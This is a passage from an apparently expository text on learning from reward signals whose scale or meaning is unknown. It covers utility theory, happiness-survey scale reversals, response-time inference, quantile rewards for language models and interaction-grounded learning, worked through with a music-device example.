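Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility contains the same argument. They showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation. An observer can learn the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes by varying the odds and noting when the person switches from one lottery to another. The device's sensor reports on outcomes after they happen, so it provides no data on which gambles the listener accepts or refuses.

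A link that is only slightly curved does limited damage. Suppose g(r) never differs from ar + b by more than ε. In a task that never ends, measuring a policy's return in signal instead of ar + b can then change it by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest signal may gain that much while the best policy loses as much, so its true regret is at most

2ε/[a(1 − γ)].

If a = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the regret is at most 2, whereas one extra unit of pleasure at every step adds 10 to the total discounted reward. If the signal is instead the square of a reward between 0 and 9, the closest straight line is 9r − 10.125, which is off by up to 10.125, and the bound on the regret rises to 22.5. That is a quarter of 90, the difference in total discounted reward between a constant reward of 9 and a constant reward of 0.

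### Comparing whole stretches of behaviour

Because returns add up rewards over time, comparing them can reveal some of the information about gaps that lotteries reveal. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who compares the returns of any two stretches of behaviour without error. The stretches may have different lengths, and either can be compared with doing nothing, which has a return of 0.

Comparing single steps shows the order of their rewards, and comparing a step with doing nothing shows whether its reward is positive, zero or negative. So if two reward functions give the same result in every comparison, they can differ only by a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, apart from arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur. Such a transformation keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero rewards at zero. Squaring non-negative rewards is one example, but adding 2 to every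 reward is not, because it turns a zero into a 2.

Longer stretches may narrow the possibilities further. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. At γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. A reward function that preserves this tie must make the second reward 1.9 times the first, so only the scale is undetermined. Squaring the rewards would change them to 1 and 3.61 and break the tie.

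In another example, the agent takes one rewarded step and receives zero after that. Any positive reward for that step gives the same verdicts, so the judge reveals only the reward's sign. Their Theorem 3.10 shows that these two environments are the extremes. In every environment, positive scaling leaves the verdicts unchanged, and apart from changes to impossible steps, only zero-preserving monotonic transformations can do so.

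A judge who compares returns has already added up the rewards, and so avoids the mistakes that come from addition and episode length. The judge's ranking is still not enough for choices that involve chance, because ranking returns of 0, 5 and 9 does not show whether 5 for certain is better than an even chance of 0 or 9. The music device's sensor provides even less information than this judge, because it orders single moments rather than whole sessions.

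### Average happiness in surveys

Economists face the same problem when they compare the average happiness of two groups. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The answers have an order, but nobody knows how much happiness separates them. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers almost never determine which group has the higher average happiness.

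In the article's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang state what a comparison would need if one assumed nothing about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. With three possible answers, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only under three conditions:

- nobody in A gives the lowest answer;
- nobody in B gives the highest answer;
- the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

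The conditions are strict because a single person who gives the lowest answer could be arbitrarily miserable, and one who gives the highest could be arbitrarily happy. Bond and Lang looked in nine areas of happiness research for groups that met the equivalent conditions and found none.

One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment. It randomly offered some families in public housing in very poor areas a rent voucher they could use only where the poverty rate was below 10%. Among families who used the voucher, 26.2% later said they were very happy, 56.4% pretty happy and 17.4% not too happy. Among comparable families who were not offered one, the figures were 24.2%, 47.0% and 28.8%.

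Bond and Lang first assume that happiness is normally distributed within each group. Setting the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1 gives a mean of 0.60 for the families who moved and 0.44 for those who stayed. But the standard deviations are 0.63 and 0.79, so happiness varies more among the families who stayed. The two distributions cross at about the 83rd percentile, so neither dominates the other, and the families who stayed are more likely to be extremely happy.

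The next step is to replace every happiness value h by exp(ch), where c is a positive constant. This is an increasing transformation, so each person would still give the same answer to the survey. It also stretches the top of the scale. The average of exp(ch) in a normal group with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so a wide spread raises the average, and it counts for more as c grows. The two groups' averages become equal at c = 1.33, and for any larger c the families who stayed are happier on average. Bond and Lang point out that this does not require a bizarre distribution. At c = 1.33, happiness in both groups is less skewed than income in the United States.

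Rescoring the three answers could not have produced this reversal. The movers were more likely to say they were very happy and less likely to say they were not too happy, so they have the higher average under any scores that increase with happiness. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, the movers average 1.09 and the others 0.95. The reversal depends on assumed differences between people who gave the same answer. A sensor with a continuous reading would record such differences, so the device could check directly whether the two distributions cross.

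Under the normal assumption, if the two standard deviations were exactly equal, the distribution with the higher mean would dominate, which would settle the comparison. Bond and Lang rejected equal standard deviations in every case they could test. In an earlier version of the article, they add that estimated distributions almost always cross in large samples, so some increasing transformation can reverse the ranking.

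Some findings are much harder to reverse than others. In British data, married men are happier than never-married men if happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, but a mild stretch at the top of the scale (c = 0.32) reverses the result. Reversing the same finding for women requires stretching the bottom of the scale so far that married women's average happiness lies around the lowest 0.1% of their distribution. Country rankings are especially unstable. Nigeria is the happiest of 59 countries under one transformation and the least happy under another, though Uzbekistan always ranks between second and eighth.

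In these reversals, Bond and Lang also assume that everyone translates feelings into answers in the same way. When a survey offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang could test this assumption within a family of normal and related distributions, and they rejected it every time. If women and men need different amounts of happiness before they say "very happy", their answers don't reliably show who is happier.

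### How curved is the scale in practice?

Bond and Lang show that the rankings can be reversed in principle, but only under certain links between happiness and survey answers. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that people use answer scales in a roughly linear way. In German survey data, they find that reversals are impossible or implausible for many demographic variables. They also show that a reversal requires a factor to have different effects at different levels of happiness. If moving home had made everyone happier by the same amount, movers would be happier at every point in the distribution, and no increasing transformation could reverse the result. In Bond and Lang's alternative account of the housing experiment, most families gained, but a few very happy ones lost something in their old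 neighbourhood that they could not replace.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested the linearity claim with a new experiment and found only mild departures from it. They then recalculated more than 30,000 published estimates from over 80 papers, allowing for similar departures. The signs of the estimates hardly ever changed, but their relative sizes became unreliable. Another version of the paper, with more than 40,000 estimates, has the same results for signs and relative sizes. However, the first version reports that statistical inference becomes unreliable, while the other reports that statistical significance is largely robust.

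This helps anyone who only wants to know whether moving home makes people happier, but it helps less with a decision that trades one effect against another. Assuming happiness is normally distributed, Bond and Lang estimate that a percentage point of unemployment lowers national happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. Stretching the top of the scale mildly, with c = 0.375, makes a point of each equally bad. A government choosing between them needs to know the ratio of the two effects as well as their signs. A reinforcement-learning agent makes the same kind of trade whenever it accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later.

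The evidence for mild curvature is also limited to surveys, where people may try to space their answers evenly. This doesn't apply to bodily signals such as sweating, so researchers would have to measure their curvature separately.

### Using response times to measure strength

A second signal can sometimes show how large the gaps between rewards are. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, which researchers call the chronometric effect. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer used it in 2021 to infer preferences from choices that include mistakes. Their identifying assumption is that the stronger the preference at the moment of choice, the shorter the response time.

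Suppose a listener repeatedly chooses between tracks A and B. On each occasion, the difference in value that the listener feels is v, which equals the true difference in reward plus noise that averages zero. The listener chooses A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and takes less time the further v is from zero. Then A has at least as high a reward as B if, for every deadline t,

P(A chosen by time t) ≥ P(B chosen by time t).

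The proof uses only the order of the response times. Because faster choices reflect stronger preferences, the condition means that for every strength s, the listener prefers A by s or more at least as often as they prefer B by s or more. The positive values of v therefore at least balance the negative ones, so the average of v, which is the true difference in reward, is not negative. This is stochastic dominance again, applied to the strengths of the preferences for A and for B.

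Choices alone would not show which track is better. Suppose v is +1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%. The listener chooses A more often, but B is better, because the true average difference is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The problem is visible in the response times, because every choice of B is faster than every choice of A. The listener has made more choices of B by an early deadline but more of A by a late one, so the condition fails in both directions, and even with response times the data do not show which track is better. With a different decreasing link, the same times would fit a v of −1.2 instead of −3, and A would then be better by 0.12.

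In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) apply the idea to happiness surveys. They explain that response times carry information about differences in feeling among people who give the same answer, and Bond and Lang's reversal of the housing result arises from those differences. In an online survey, people first gave a broad answer and then said in a follow-up how strongly it applied. Those who went on to choose an extreme answer, such as "very happy" or "very unhappy", had answered the first question faster. The estimated difference was −0.803, with a standard error of 0.174, and it was still −0.657 when each person's answers were compared only with their own other answers.

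The effect is clear on average, but in the simplest regression the follow-up answer explained less than half a percent of the variation in response times. A device could learn almost nothing from one fast answer and would need a great many. The proof also requires more than an average effect. It assumes that a stronger feeling always produces a faster response, which fails if a listener pauses because the phone rings.

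In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) characterise more generally which properties of a hidden variable can be inferred from response times. They use the result to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. The order of people's answers could not answer this question, because it depends on how much levels of happiness differ.

A more detailed model of the decision can recover the size of the preference as well as its direction. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices, evidence moves randomly, with an average drift v towards the better option, until it reaches a threshold at distance a on either side. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If the noise has unit variance, the average choice is tanh(av) and the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). Dividing the first by the second gives v/a, so if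 the drift is proportional to the difference in reward, this ratio recovers that difference up to a positive scale factor.

Decision times are especially useful when the choices are nearly unanimous. At a = 1, a listener chooses the better track 99.75% of the time if v = 3 and 99.97% of the time if v = 4. Telling these two values apart from the choices alone takes thousands of observations, but the average decision time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. The extra precision depends on a specific account of how people decide, which the designer has to justify separately.

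### Goals that need only the order

A designer who cannot learn the gaps can instead choose a goal that does not depend on them. For instance, the device could maximise the median outcome, because an increasing link never changes which outcome is in the middle. However, the median does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are, so the device would choose a 51% chance of 6 and a 49% chance of −1,000 over a certain 5.

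Paul Weng proposed another approach in 2011 for decision processes with ordinal rewards, where the designer knows only the order of the rewards. He used reference points to compare policies. In a simple version of this idea, the designer fixes a set of reference outcomes, such as all the tracks the device played last month. Each new outcome gets a score equal to the share of reference outcomes that were no better than it. Every increasing link gives the same scores, and because the scores are numbers, an ordinary learning algorithm can add and average them.

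Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use such scores to train language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a prompt. Their method starts from a fixed reference model and a reward function R that scores answers. For each prompt x, the reference model produces some answers y′, and the quantile reward of an answer y is

R_q(x, y) = P(R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y)).

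An answer that scores at least as well as 80% of the reference answers has a quantile reward of 0.8. Training then maximises the average quantile reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Matrenok and colleagues chose quantiles to avoid a computational difficulty, not because they doubted the scale of R. The best policy under this kind of objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Rare answers with very high rewards dominate Z, which makes it hard to estimate. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. If the original rewards are continuous, quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, so Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1).

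Experiments with quantile rewards showed that a model can learn well from ranks, without the gaps between rewards. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed an average of 20.9% of the test cases before training and 32.7% after. The best of three competing methods reached 30.2%. For general conversation, training with quantile rewards was usually at or near the top, although with a second model it did no better than its competitors on several measures. The experiments did not test whether ranks lead to the best policy for a hidden reward, because the experimenters already had the reward function they wanted to maximise.

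Replacing a reward by its quantile changes the best policy. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the new optimum as an approximation to best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here N is 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1. Picking the best of 11 finished answers requires only their order, because the outcomes are certain. They also prove that, for small enough β, many further increasing transformations of the quantile don't change the optimum. In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum, and taking the logarithm of the quantile made the results slightly worse in preliminary tests.

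Because the method ranks each answer only against other answers to the same prompt, it discards any difference in reward between prompts. This does no harm when the model handles each prompt separately. But a music device that ranked morning tracks and evening tracks separately would have no basis for giving up a little pleasure in the morning to gain much more in the evening.

Quantile scores also make the best choice depend on the reference outcomes. Suppose two devices each choose between a track that is certain to give the listener a pleasure of 5 and a shuffle that is equally likely to give 0 or 9. On the first device, 20% of past tracks gave 0, 60% gave 5 and 20% gave 9, so these outcomes score 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The certain track scores 0.8 and the shuffle averages 0.6, so the device plays the certain track. On the second device, the shares were 20%, 20% and 60%, so the scores are 0.2,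 0.4 and 1. The shuffle still averages 0.6, but the certain track scores only 0.4, so the device shuffles. The listener's pleasure from each option is the same on both devices, so the choices differ only because the playing histories differ.

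## Learning from a signal whose meaning is unknown

Suppose the music device has a camera instead of electrodes and photographs the listener's face after each track. One person grins when a song pleases them, another closes their eyes, and the device hasn't been told what any expression means. Xie and colleagues call this problem interaction-grounded learning. They prove that a learner can solve it without labelled examples if three assumptions hold. Their motivating cases include a smart speaker whose owner has their own ways of showing annoyance, and brain-controlled devices, which usually need laborious training on labelled recordings and regular recalibration.

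### Three assumptions about the feedback

In each round, the learner observes a context x (such as the hour and the weather), chooses one of K actions and receives a feedback vector y, here a photograph. The round also produces a reward r, which is 1 if the listener enjoyed the track and 0 if not, but the learner never observes it. Actions do not influence later contexts, so each round is a separate problem. The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected reward per round, which is the share of tracks the listener enjoys.

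The learner searches for a policy and a reward decoder at the same time. The decoder ψ turns each feedback vector into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the reward. Xie and colleagues assume that:

- the feedback is informative, so some available decoder gives a higher average output after a reward of 1 than after a reward of 0;
- the feedback is conditionally independent of the context and the action given the reward, so pleased faces have the same range of expressions whichever track caused the pleasure and whatever the hour;
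- random actions mostly fail, so a device that picks tracks blindly will usually displease the listener.

### The same constant for every policy

Xie and colleagues score each policy by how far its decoded reward exceeds that of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. If the learner instead looked for the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward, it could pick a decoder that outputs 1 for every photograph, which would give every policy a perfect score. Subtracting the bad policy's decoded reward reduces the score from any constant decoder to zero.

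Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output when the reward is 1, and ψ₀ its average output when the reward is 0. Conditional independence guarantees that these two averages are the same for every context and action. Since the policy π earns a reward of 1 with probability V(π), its average decoded reward is

V(π, ψ) = V(π)ψ₁ + [1 − V(π)]ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π)(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The same formula holds for the bad policy, with the same ψ₀ and ψ₁. Subtracting one from the other removes ψ₀ and leaves

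V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = [V(π) − V(π_bad)] × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

A policy's decoded advantage over the bad policy is its true advantage times Δψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀, where ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the decoder's average outputs after a success and after a failure. Δψ is the same for every policy, so a poor decoder shrinks every advantage by the same factor. For example, suppose the decoder averages 0.9 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, so Δψ = 0.7. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a decoded reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has 0.27. The difference is 0.49, which is Δψ times the true difference in success rates, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

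### How rare success fixes the direction

The product is also positive when both factors are negative, so a decoder that labels displeasure as pleasure gets a positive score when paired with a policy that displeases the listener as often as possible. The same reversal was possible with the electrode readings.

Knowing that random actions mostly fail is enough to rule out the reversed pair, because it limits how high that pair can score. A policy's success rate cannot be below 0, so it can be worse than the random policy by at most V(π_bad). Since Δψ cannot be below −1, the reversed pair scores at most V(π_bad). If ten tracks are available and exactly one suits each context, random choice succeeds 10% of the time, so the reversed pair scores at most 0.1, while the best policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9.

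Formally, Xie and colleagues require the correct pair to score at least V(π_bad) + η for some positive margin η. This also lets the learner check its decoder without labels. If the learner's score exceeds V(π_bad) by more than the possible sampling error, the decoder must have the right direction. The check requires an upper limit on V(π_bad), which has to come from outside the data.

With two actions, random choice never earns a low enough reward to distinguish the correct policy and decoder from their reverse. Its expected reward in each context is halfway between those of the better and worse actions, so always choosing the better action gains exactly as much over random choice as always choosing the worse one loses. If the learner can also reverse any decoder, the correct and reversed pairs tie. For example, if one of two tracks always pleases the listener and the other never does, both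 pairs score 0.5.

The device still has no information about which expressions signal pleasure. It assumes only that pleasure is rare when tracks are played at random, which is a direction assumption about how often success occurs rather than about the signal. This assumption fails for a listener who enjoys almost everything. If random tracks pleased them 80% of the time, the device could mistake displeasure for the rare success and learn to find the few tracks they hate.

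### The algorithm and its regret

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, E2G, alternates between random actions and its best current policy. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Choose one action uniformly at random and record the context, action and feedback.
2. Using all the random rounds so far, find the policy and decoder that maximise the average of Kψ(y)π(a | x) minus the average of ψ(y).
3. Follow that policy for a number of rounds that grows over time.

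The factor K is needed because the random policy takes each action only one time in K, so each record has to count K times in an estimate of how a different policy would have done.

At first the algorithm skips step 3, because with little data the reversed pair could win by chance. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, this initial phase lasts 2K²/η² rounds. With K = 10 actions and a margin of η = 0.8, that is about 313 rounds, but a margin of 0.08 requires 31,250.

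Total regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. To see why, suppose the learner takes n random actions. It loses about n in reward while taking them, and the remaining error of about 1/√n in its estimates loses it about T/√n over the other rounds. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3), and it then grows at the same rate. Average regret per round falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The bound is inversely proportional to the Δψ of the best decoder, so a less informative signal slows learning but doesn't change what the learner eventually finds.

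### Handwritten digits and the failure of clustering

In the first experiments, the context was an image of a handwritten digit, the action was a guess from 0 to 9, and the feedback was another image, showing a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong. The learner was not told what either feedback image meant. After 60,000 random guesses, its policy named 82.2% of new digits correctly, averaged over 16 runs. A learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 85.6%, 3.4 percentage points higher, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. All three used simple linear models.

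The reversal was also a problem in practice. Xie and colleagues found that their optimiser could easily settle on the worst policy and the reversed decoder, because this pair is a local optimum. They restarted training when the score stayed too low, and flipped the decoder if it labelled more than half of the random guesses as successes.

Sorting the feedback into two groups and treating the smaller one as successes would solve this task, since zeros and ones look different. To show that this can't work in general, Xie and colleagues constructed ten versions of the task. In version i, a correct guess produces an image of the digit i, and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. Under random guessing, every digit then appears 10% of the time in all ten versions. A method that groups the feedback without considering contexts and actions must therefore give the same decoder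 in each version. In the version where the digit this decoder rates lowest means success, the resulting policy never guesses correctly.

Interaction-grounded learning can tell the versions apart because it also takes into account what the learner can make happen. In version 3, a policy that names every digit correctly produces an image of a three every time, while random guessing produces one 10% of the time, for a score of 0.9. No policy can make any other digit appear so reliably. For example, deliberately guessing wrong raises the frequency of fours only from 10% to about 11%.

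### When an action affects the signal directly

The identity depends on ψ₀ and ψ₁ being the same for all actions. Suppose a sensor fires with probability 0.8 when the listener is pleased and 0.3 when they are not, and that two tracks please them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average readings are

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5,

so the device prefers the right track. Now suppose the second track is also loud and exciting, which adds 0.2 to the chance of firing whether or not the listener is pleased. Its average reading rises to 0.7, and the device switches to the worse track. The true difference in reward, 0.2, contributes only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the difference in readings, so any excitement effect above 0.1 reverses the order.

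More readings would not reveal the mistake, because two unexciting tracks that pleased the listener with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 would also produce averages of 0.6 and 0.7. The device makes this mistake even though it is correctly set to treat firing as a good sign, so knowing the signal's direction does not prevent it.

Xie and colleagues consider the independence assumption reasonable for a speaker whose owner has a personal vocabulary of approval, but not for raw brain recordings, where each reading resembles the one before. They suggest first removing the influence of context and action, as neuroscientists often do by fitting a regression and keeping the residuals. This can also remove the reward. If the device subtracts each track's average reading to remove the excitement, both tracks in the example average zero, and the evidence about which one is better is lost too.

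### Allowing the feedback to depend on the action

Researchers have since weakened the independence assumption, but no method can drop it entirely. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which the feedback is a copy of the context and the action. If the context and action determine the reward, the feedback does too, but the learner learns nothing from it because it already knew both.

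Their method lets the feedback depend on the action in any way, as long as it does not depend on the context once the action and reward are known. The original method can fail badly under this weaker assumption. In their example, ten contexts and ten actions carry the numbers 1 to 10, and an action succeeds if its number matches the context's. The feedback is the last digit of the action's number plus the reward. The perfect policy produces all ten digits equally often, and so does the random policy, so the perfect policy scores zero with every decoder. A policy that always takes action 1 produces the digit 1 in nine contexts out of ten. With a decoder that counts a 1 as success it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it succeeds only 10% of the time. (The paper gives 0.9 for a similar pair, because its calculation treats action 1 as correct in every context.)

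The 2022 method avoids this by never comparing the feedback from different actions directly. For each action separately, it looks for a function f of the context and a decoder ψ of the feedback that vary together as much as possible. If the action succeeds with probability ρ, the covariance between the two is

ρ(1 − ρ)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the averages of f over the rounds in which the action succeeded and failed. The reward is the only remaining route by which the context can affect the feedback, so the largest covariance goes to a decoder that separates success from failure. An exciting track is exciting at every hour. If the listener enjoys it more in the evening, any difference between morning and evening photographs must come from the pleasure.

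In return, the method needs several things that the original did not:

- The context must help predict whether each action succeeds. A track that the listener likes equally at all hours gives the method nothing to work with.
- Some available decoder must recover the reward perfectly from the feedback and action. The on-off sensor above does not allow this, because it fires after some failures and stays silent after some successes. Each track would have its own unknown error rates, and the device could not compare averages between tracks.
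- The covariance is the same if both f and ψ are reversed, so the direction has to be settled separately for every action. For each one, the designer needs a policy whose success rate when it takes that action is known to be clearly below one half, or clearly above it.

Random choice can serve as that policy if no single action is right more than about half the time. The number of examples the theory requires is proportional to K³, where K is the number of actions, so doubling the number of actions requires eight times as many examples.

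Xie and colleagues tested the method on 271 classification datasets, using the pair (action, reward) as feedback without telling the learner which entry was which. The new method classified 35.7% of cases correctly. The original method classified 15.7% correctly, which was worse than the 25.3% from giving the same answer every time. A learner that saw the reward reached 58.0%. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method reached 50.1%, much closer to the 58.4% of a learner that saw the reward. These results support the theory, but the feedback contained the reward without noise, which few real signals do.

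A second test simulated brain scans of a person who imagines a 7, 8 or 9, sees the device's guess and judges whether it matches. Each scan mixed the perception of the displayed number with the judgment. The original method's accuracy stayed at about 33%, no better than chance. The new method reached 89% with 1% noise, but only 64% with 10% noise.

### Searching for a decoder that makes independence true

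Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, use the independence assumption itself to choose the decoder. Their measure is conditional mutual information. I(Y; X, A | R) is the amount that the feedback Y still reveals about the context X and action A once the reward R is known, and it is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. They look for the decoder ψ whose decoded reward R_ψ minimises

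I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β × I(X, A; R_ψ).

The second term favours decoders whose output can be predicted from the context and action, which reduces the influence of random noise in the feedback. The weight β sets the strength of this term.

In noisy versions of the digit task, the method did better than E2G at every noise level tested. With 10% of the feedback replaced by misleading images, its average accuracy was between 65% and 74%, depending on the kind of noise. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 10 to 16 points. Without noise, the method had no advantage over E2G (81.6% against 82.2%). The second term mattered even without noise, since accuracy fell to 55.7% when β was zero.

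Enforcing independence does not help when the true reward violates it. In the excitement example, the device could use a decoder that treats every firing as a reward. Once we know whether the sensor fired, its reading gives no further information about the track, so this decoder satisfies independence perfectly but still scores the wrong track higher. The noise experiments show that the method tolerates occasional violations, but Hu and colleagues leave relaxing the assumption to future work. Because the objective gives a decoder and its reverse the same score, Hu and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that the policy that collected the data mostly failed.

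### Feedback that differs by user

If several people use the device, a smile may mean pleasure for one and polite disappointment for another. Maghakian and colleagues applied interaction-grounded learning to online recommendations in 2023 and reported that their algorithm could learn these differences in practice. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first regret guarantee for feedback whose meaning depends on the context, which can include the user's identity.

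The method, called inverse kinematics, infers the action from the feedback. The learner first chooses actions at random and trains a model to guess, from the context and the feedback, which action it took. Suppose there are ten tracks, and for a certain listener one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other nine with probability 0.05 each. The success probabilities add up to 1.35, so after a success, the probability that the best track was played is 0.9 / 1.35 ≈ 67%. After a failure, it is only 0.1 / 8.65 ≈ 1%, and the probability for each of the other tracks is about 11%. A photograph that makes one track much more likely than the others is therefore a sign of success, whatever expression it shows.

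The learner counts a success only when the action it took has a high enough probability under this model. In the example, the best track gets its full reward of 0.9, and every other track gets zero instead of its true 0.05. Because only the inferior tracks are underestimated, the best track still ranks first. The method replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual slope so that small errors in the model don't turn a reward into a zero.

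This method allows a signal's meaning to vary between contexts, but it makes stronger assumptions about the rewards. Success must be rare in each context, whereas E2G needs it to be rare only on average. The learner must also know in advance an upper limit M on the sum of the success probabilities and a lower limit θ on the best one, with θ(K − M)/M greater than 1. The context and feedback together must determine the reward without error. The feedback must still be independent of the action given the context and reward, so an exciting track can cause the same error here as in the original method.

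### Decisions with several steps

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks with several steps. For instance, a chatbot may ask a question, look something up and then answer, and the user reacts only at the end. In this model, the hidden reward is 0 or 1 and depends on the context, the final state and the final action. The feedback may depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on the final action or the path to that state.

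For each possible final state, the algorithm first learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible. It discards states that even this policy rarely reaches. In each remaining state, it takes random final actions, trains a model to infer the action from the feedback, and builds a reward estimate as in the single-step method. Finally, it uses these estimates to learn a policy for the whole task.

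This works only if the best action in a final state clearly stands out. There may also be states where all actions have the same expected reward c. For example, a chatbot that has lost track of the conversation could give a poor answer whatever it does next. The feedback there carries no information about the action, so the method can identify the state but cannot work out c, and Zhang and colleagues require the designer to provide c.

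In this model, the device must be given c, the average reward in states where its actions don't affect the signal. Suppose it can end a session in state B, where the listener smiles 60% of the time whatever the device does. If a smile in B means pleasure, c is 0.6, and if it means displeasure, c is 0.4. No amount of data will show which is true, because every action in B gets the same rate of smiles, and smiles may mean something different in other states. Yet if the alternative to B is a path worth 0.45, the device should choose B only if c is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues point out that such states are often obvious failures, like a generic "I don't know", to which a designer can assign zero. But the model uses one value of c for all of these states, so it doesn't cover a task where some are pleasant and others are not.

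Zhang and colleagues' bound on total regret grows as T^(3/4), where T now counts episodes, instead of T^(2/3) as in the single-step case. Leaving out other factors, the regret has three sources. Collecting N examples in a state that the learner reaches with probability ε takes N/ε episodes. Ignoring states that it reaches less often than that adds about Tε, and the remaining error in the decoder adds about T/√N. The total is lowest when N is about √T and ε is about T^(−1/4), which makes each term about T^(3/4). With 100 million episodes, for example, the learner would collect 10,000 examples per state and ignore states it could reach less than 1% of the time, and each term would be about a million. Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with 8 times in the single-step case. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this extra regret.

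They tested the method on a small artificial task with three steps and five actions, in which the feedback equalled the reward in one context and was its opposite in the other. Over 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward approached 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.729. In a second test, based on about 3,700 dialogues for booking restaurants and films, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. The decoded reward stayed below the true one in both tests, as the theory predicts.

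Learning from feedback in ordinary language can still require an assumption about the signals, even though words already have meanings. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu et al., 2025) studies this case. According to Zhang and colleagues, its regret guarantee assumes access to an oracle that reliably verifies the signals. A comment such as "too slow" then gets its meaning from the oracle, so the learner does not have to infer it from how rarely random actions succeed.

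### Rewards with three or more levels

The regret guarantees for E2G and its action-inclusive, personalised and multi-step successors assume that the hidden reward is 0 or 1, which is why the identity holds for any informative decoder. With more than two reward levels, the decoder's average output must be a positive affine function of the reward to rank all policies correctly. If it is merely increasing in the reward, it can misrank policies, as with the squared readings.

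E2G's objective does not favour a decoder of this kind. The decoder that best separates a policy from random choice outputs 1 for every level that the policy produces more often than random choice does, and 0 for the rest. Suppose random choice gives enjoyment of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Track A always gives 1, and track B gives 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The best decoder for A outputs 1 only for level 1, so A scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The best decoder for B outputs 1 only for level 2, so B scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The algorithm therefore chooses A, although B has the higher average enjoyment, 1.2 against 1.

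With more reward levels, there are also more ways to mislabel them, since two levels can be labelled in two ways, three in six and four in 24. If we know that random actions mostly fail, we can identify the most common level as the bad one, but we can't order the others or tell how far apart they are. Xie and colleagues leave the general case to future work. Maghakian and colleagues used a hidden reward with more than two states in their recommendation system, and Hu and colleagues describe that system's success as empirical.

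## Calibrating a signal with outside information

Knowing that success is rare can let a learner tell whether a signal indicates success or failure. A designer who knows more about how the signal relates to success can work out how often an action succeeds, even when actions affect the signal differently. The designer might know the sensor's error rates, trust one particular response, or have several signals whose errors have unrelated causes.

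### Known error rates

Suppose the designer knows the error rates of the on-off sensor described earlier, which fires with probability 0.8 when the listener is pleased and 0.3 when they are not. If a track pleases the listener with probability p, the sensor fires with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A track that makes it fire 60% of the time must therefore please the listener with probability (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.6.

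The correction changes the ranking of tracks only when the rates differ between them. The exciting track, which added 0.2 to the chance of firing, has rates of 0.5 and 1, so its firing frequency of 0.7 implies a success probability of only (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. A designer can learn such rates by recording the signal when the reward is known, as researchers have done with facial reactions to tasks with known pay.

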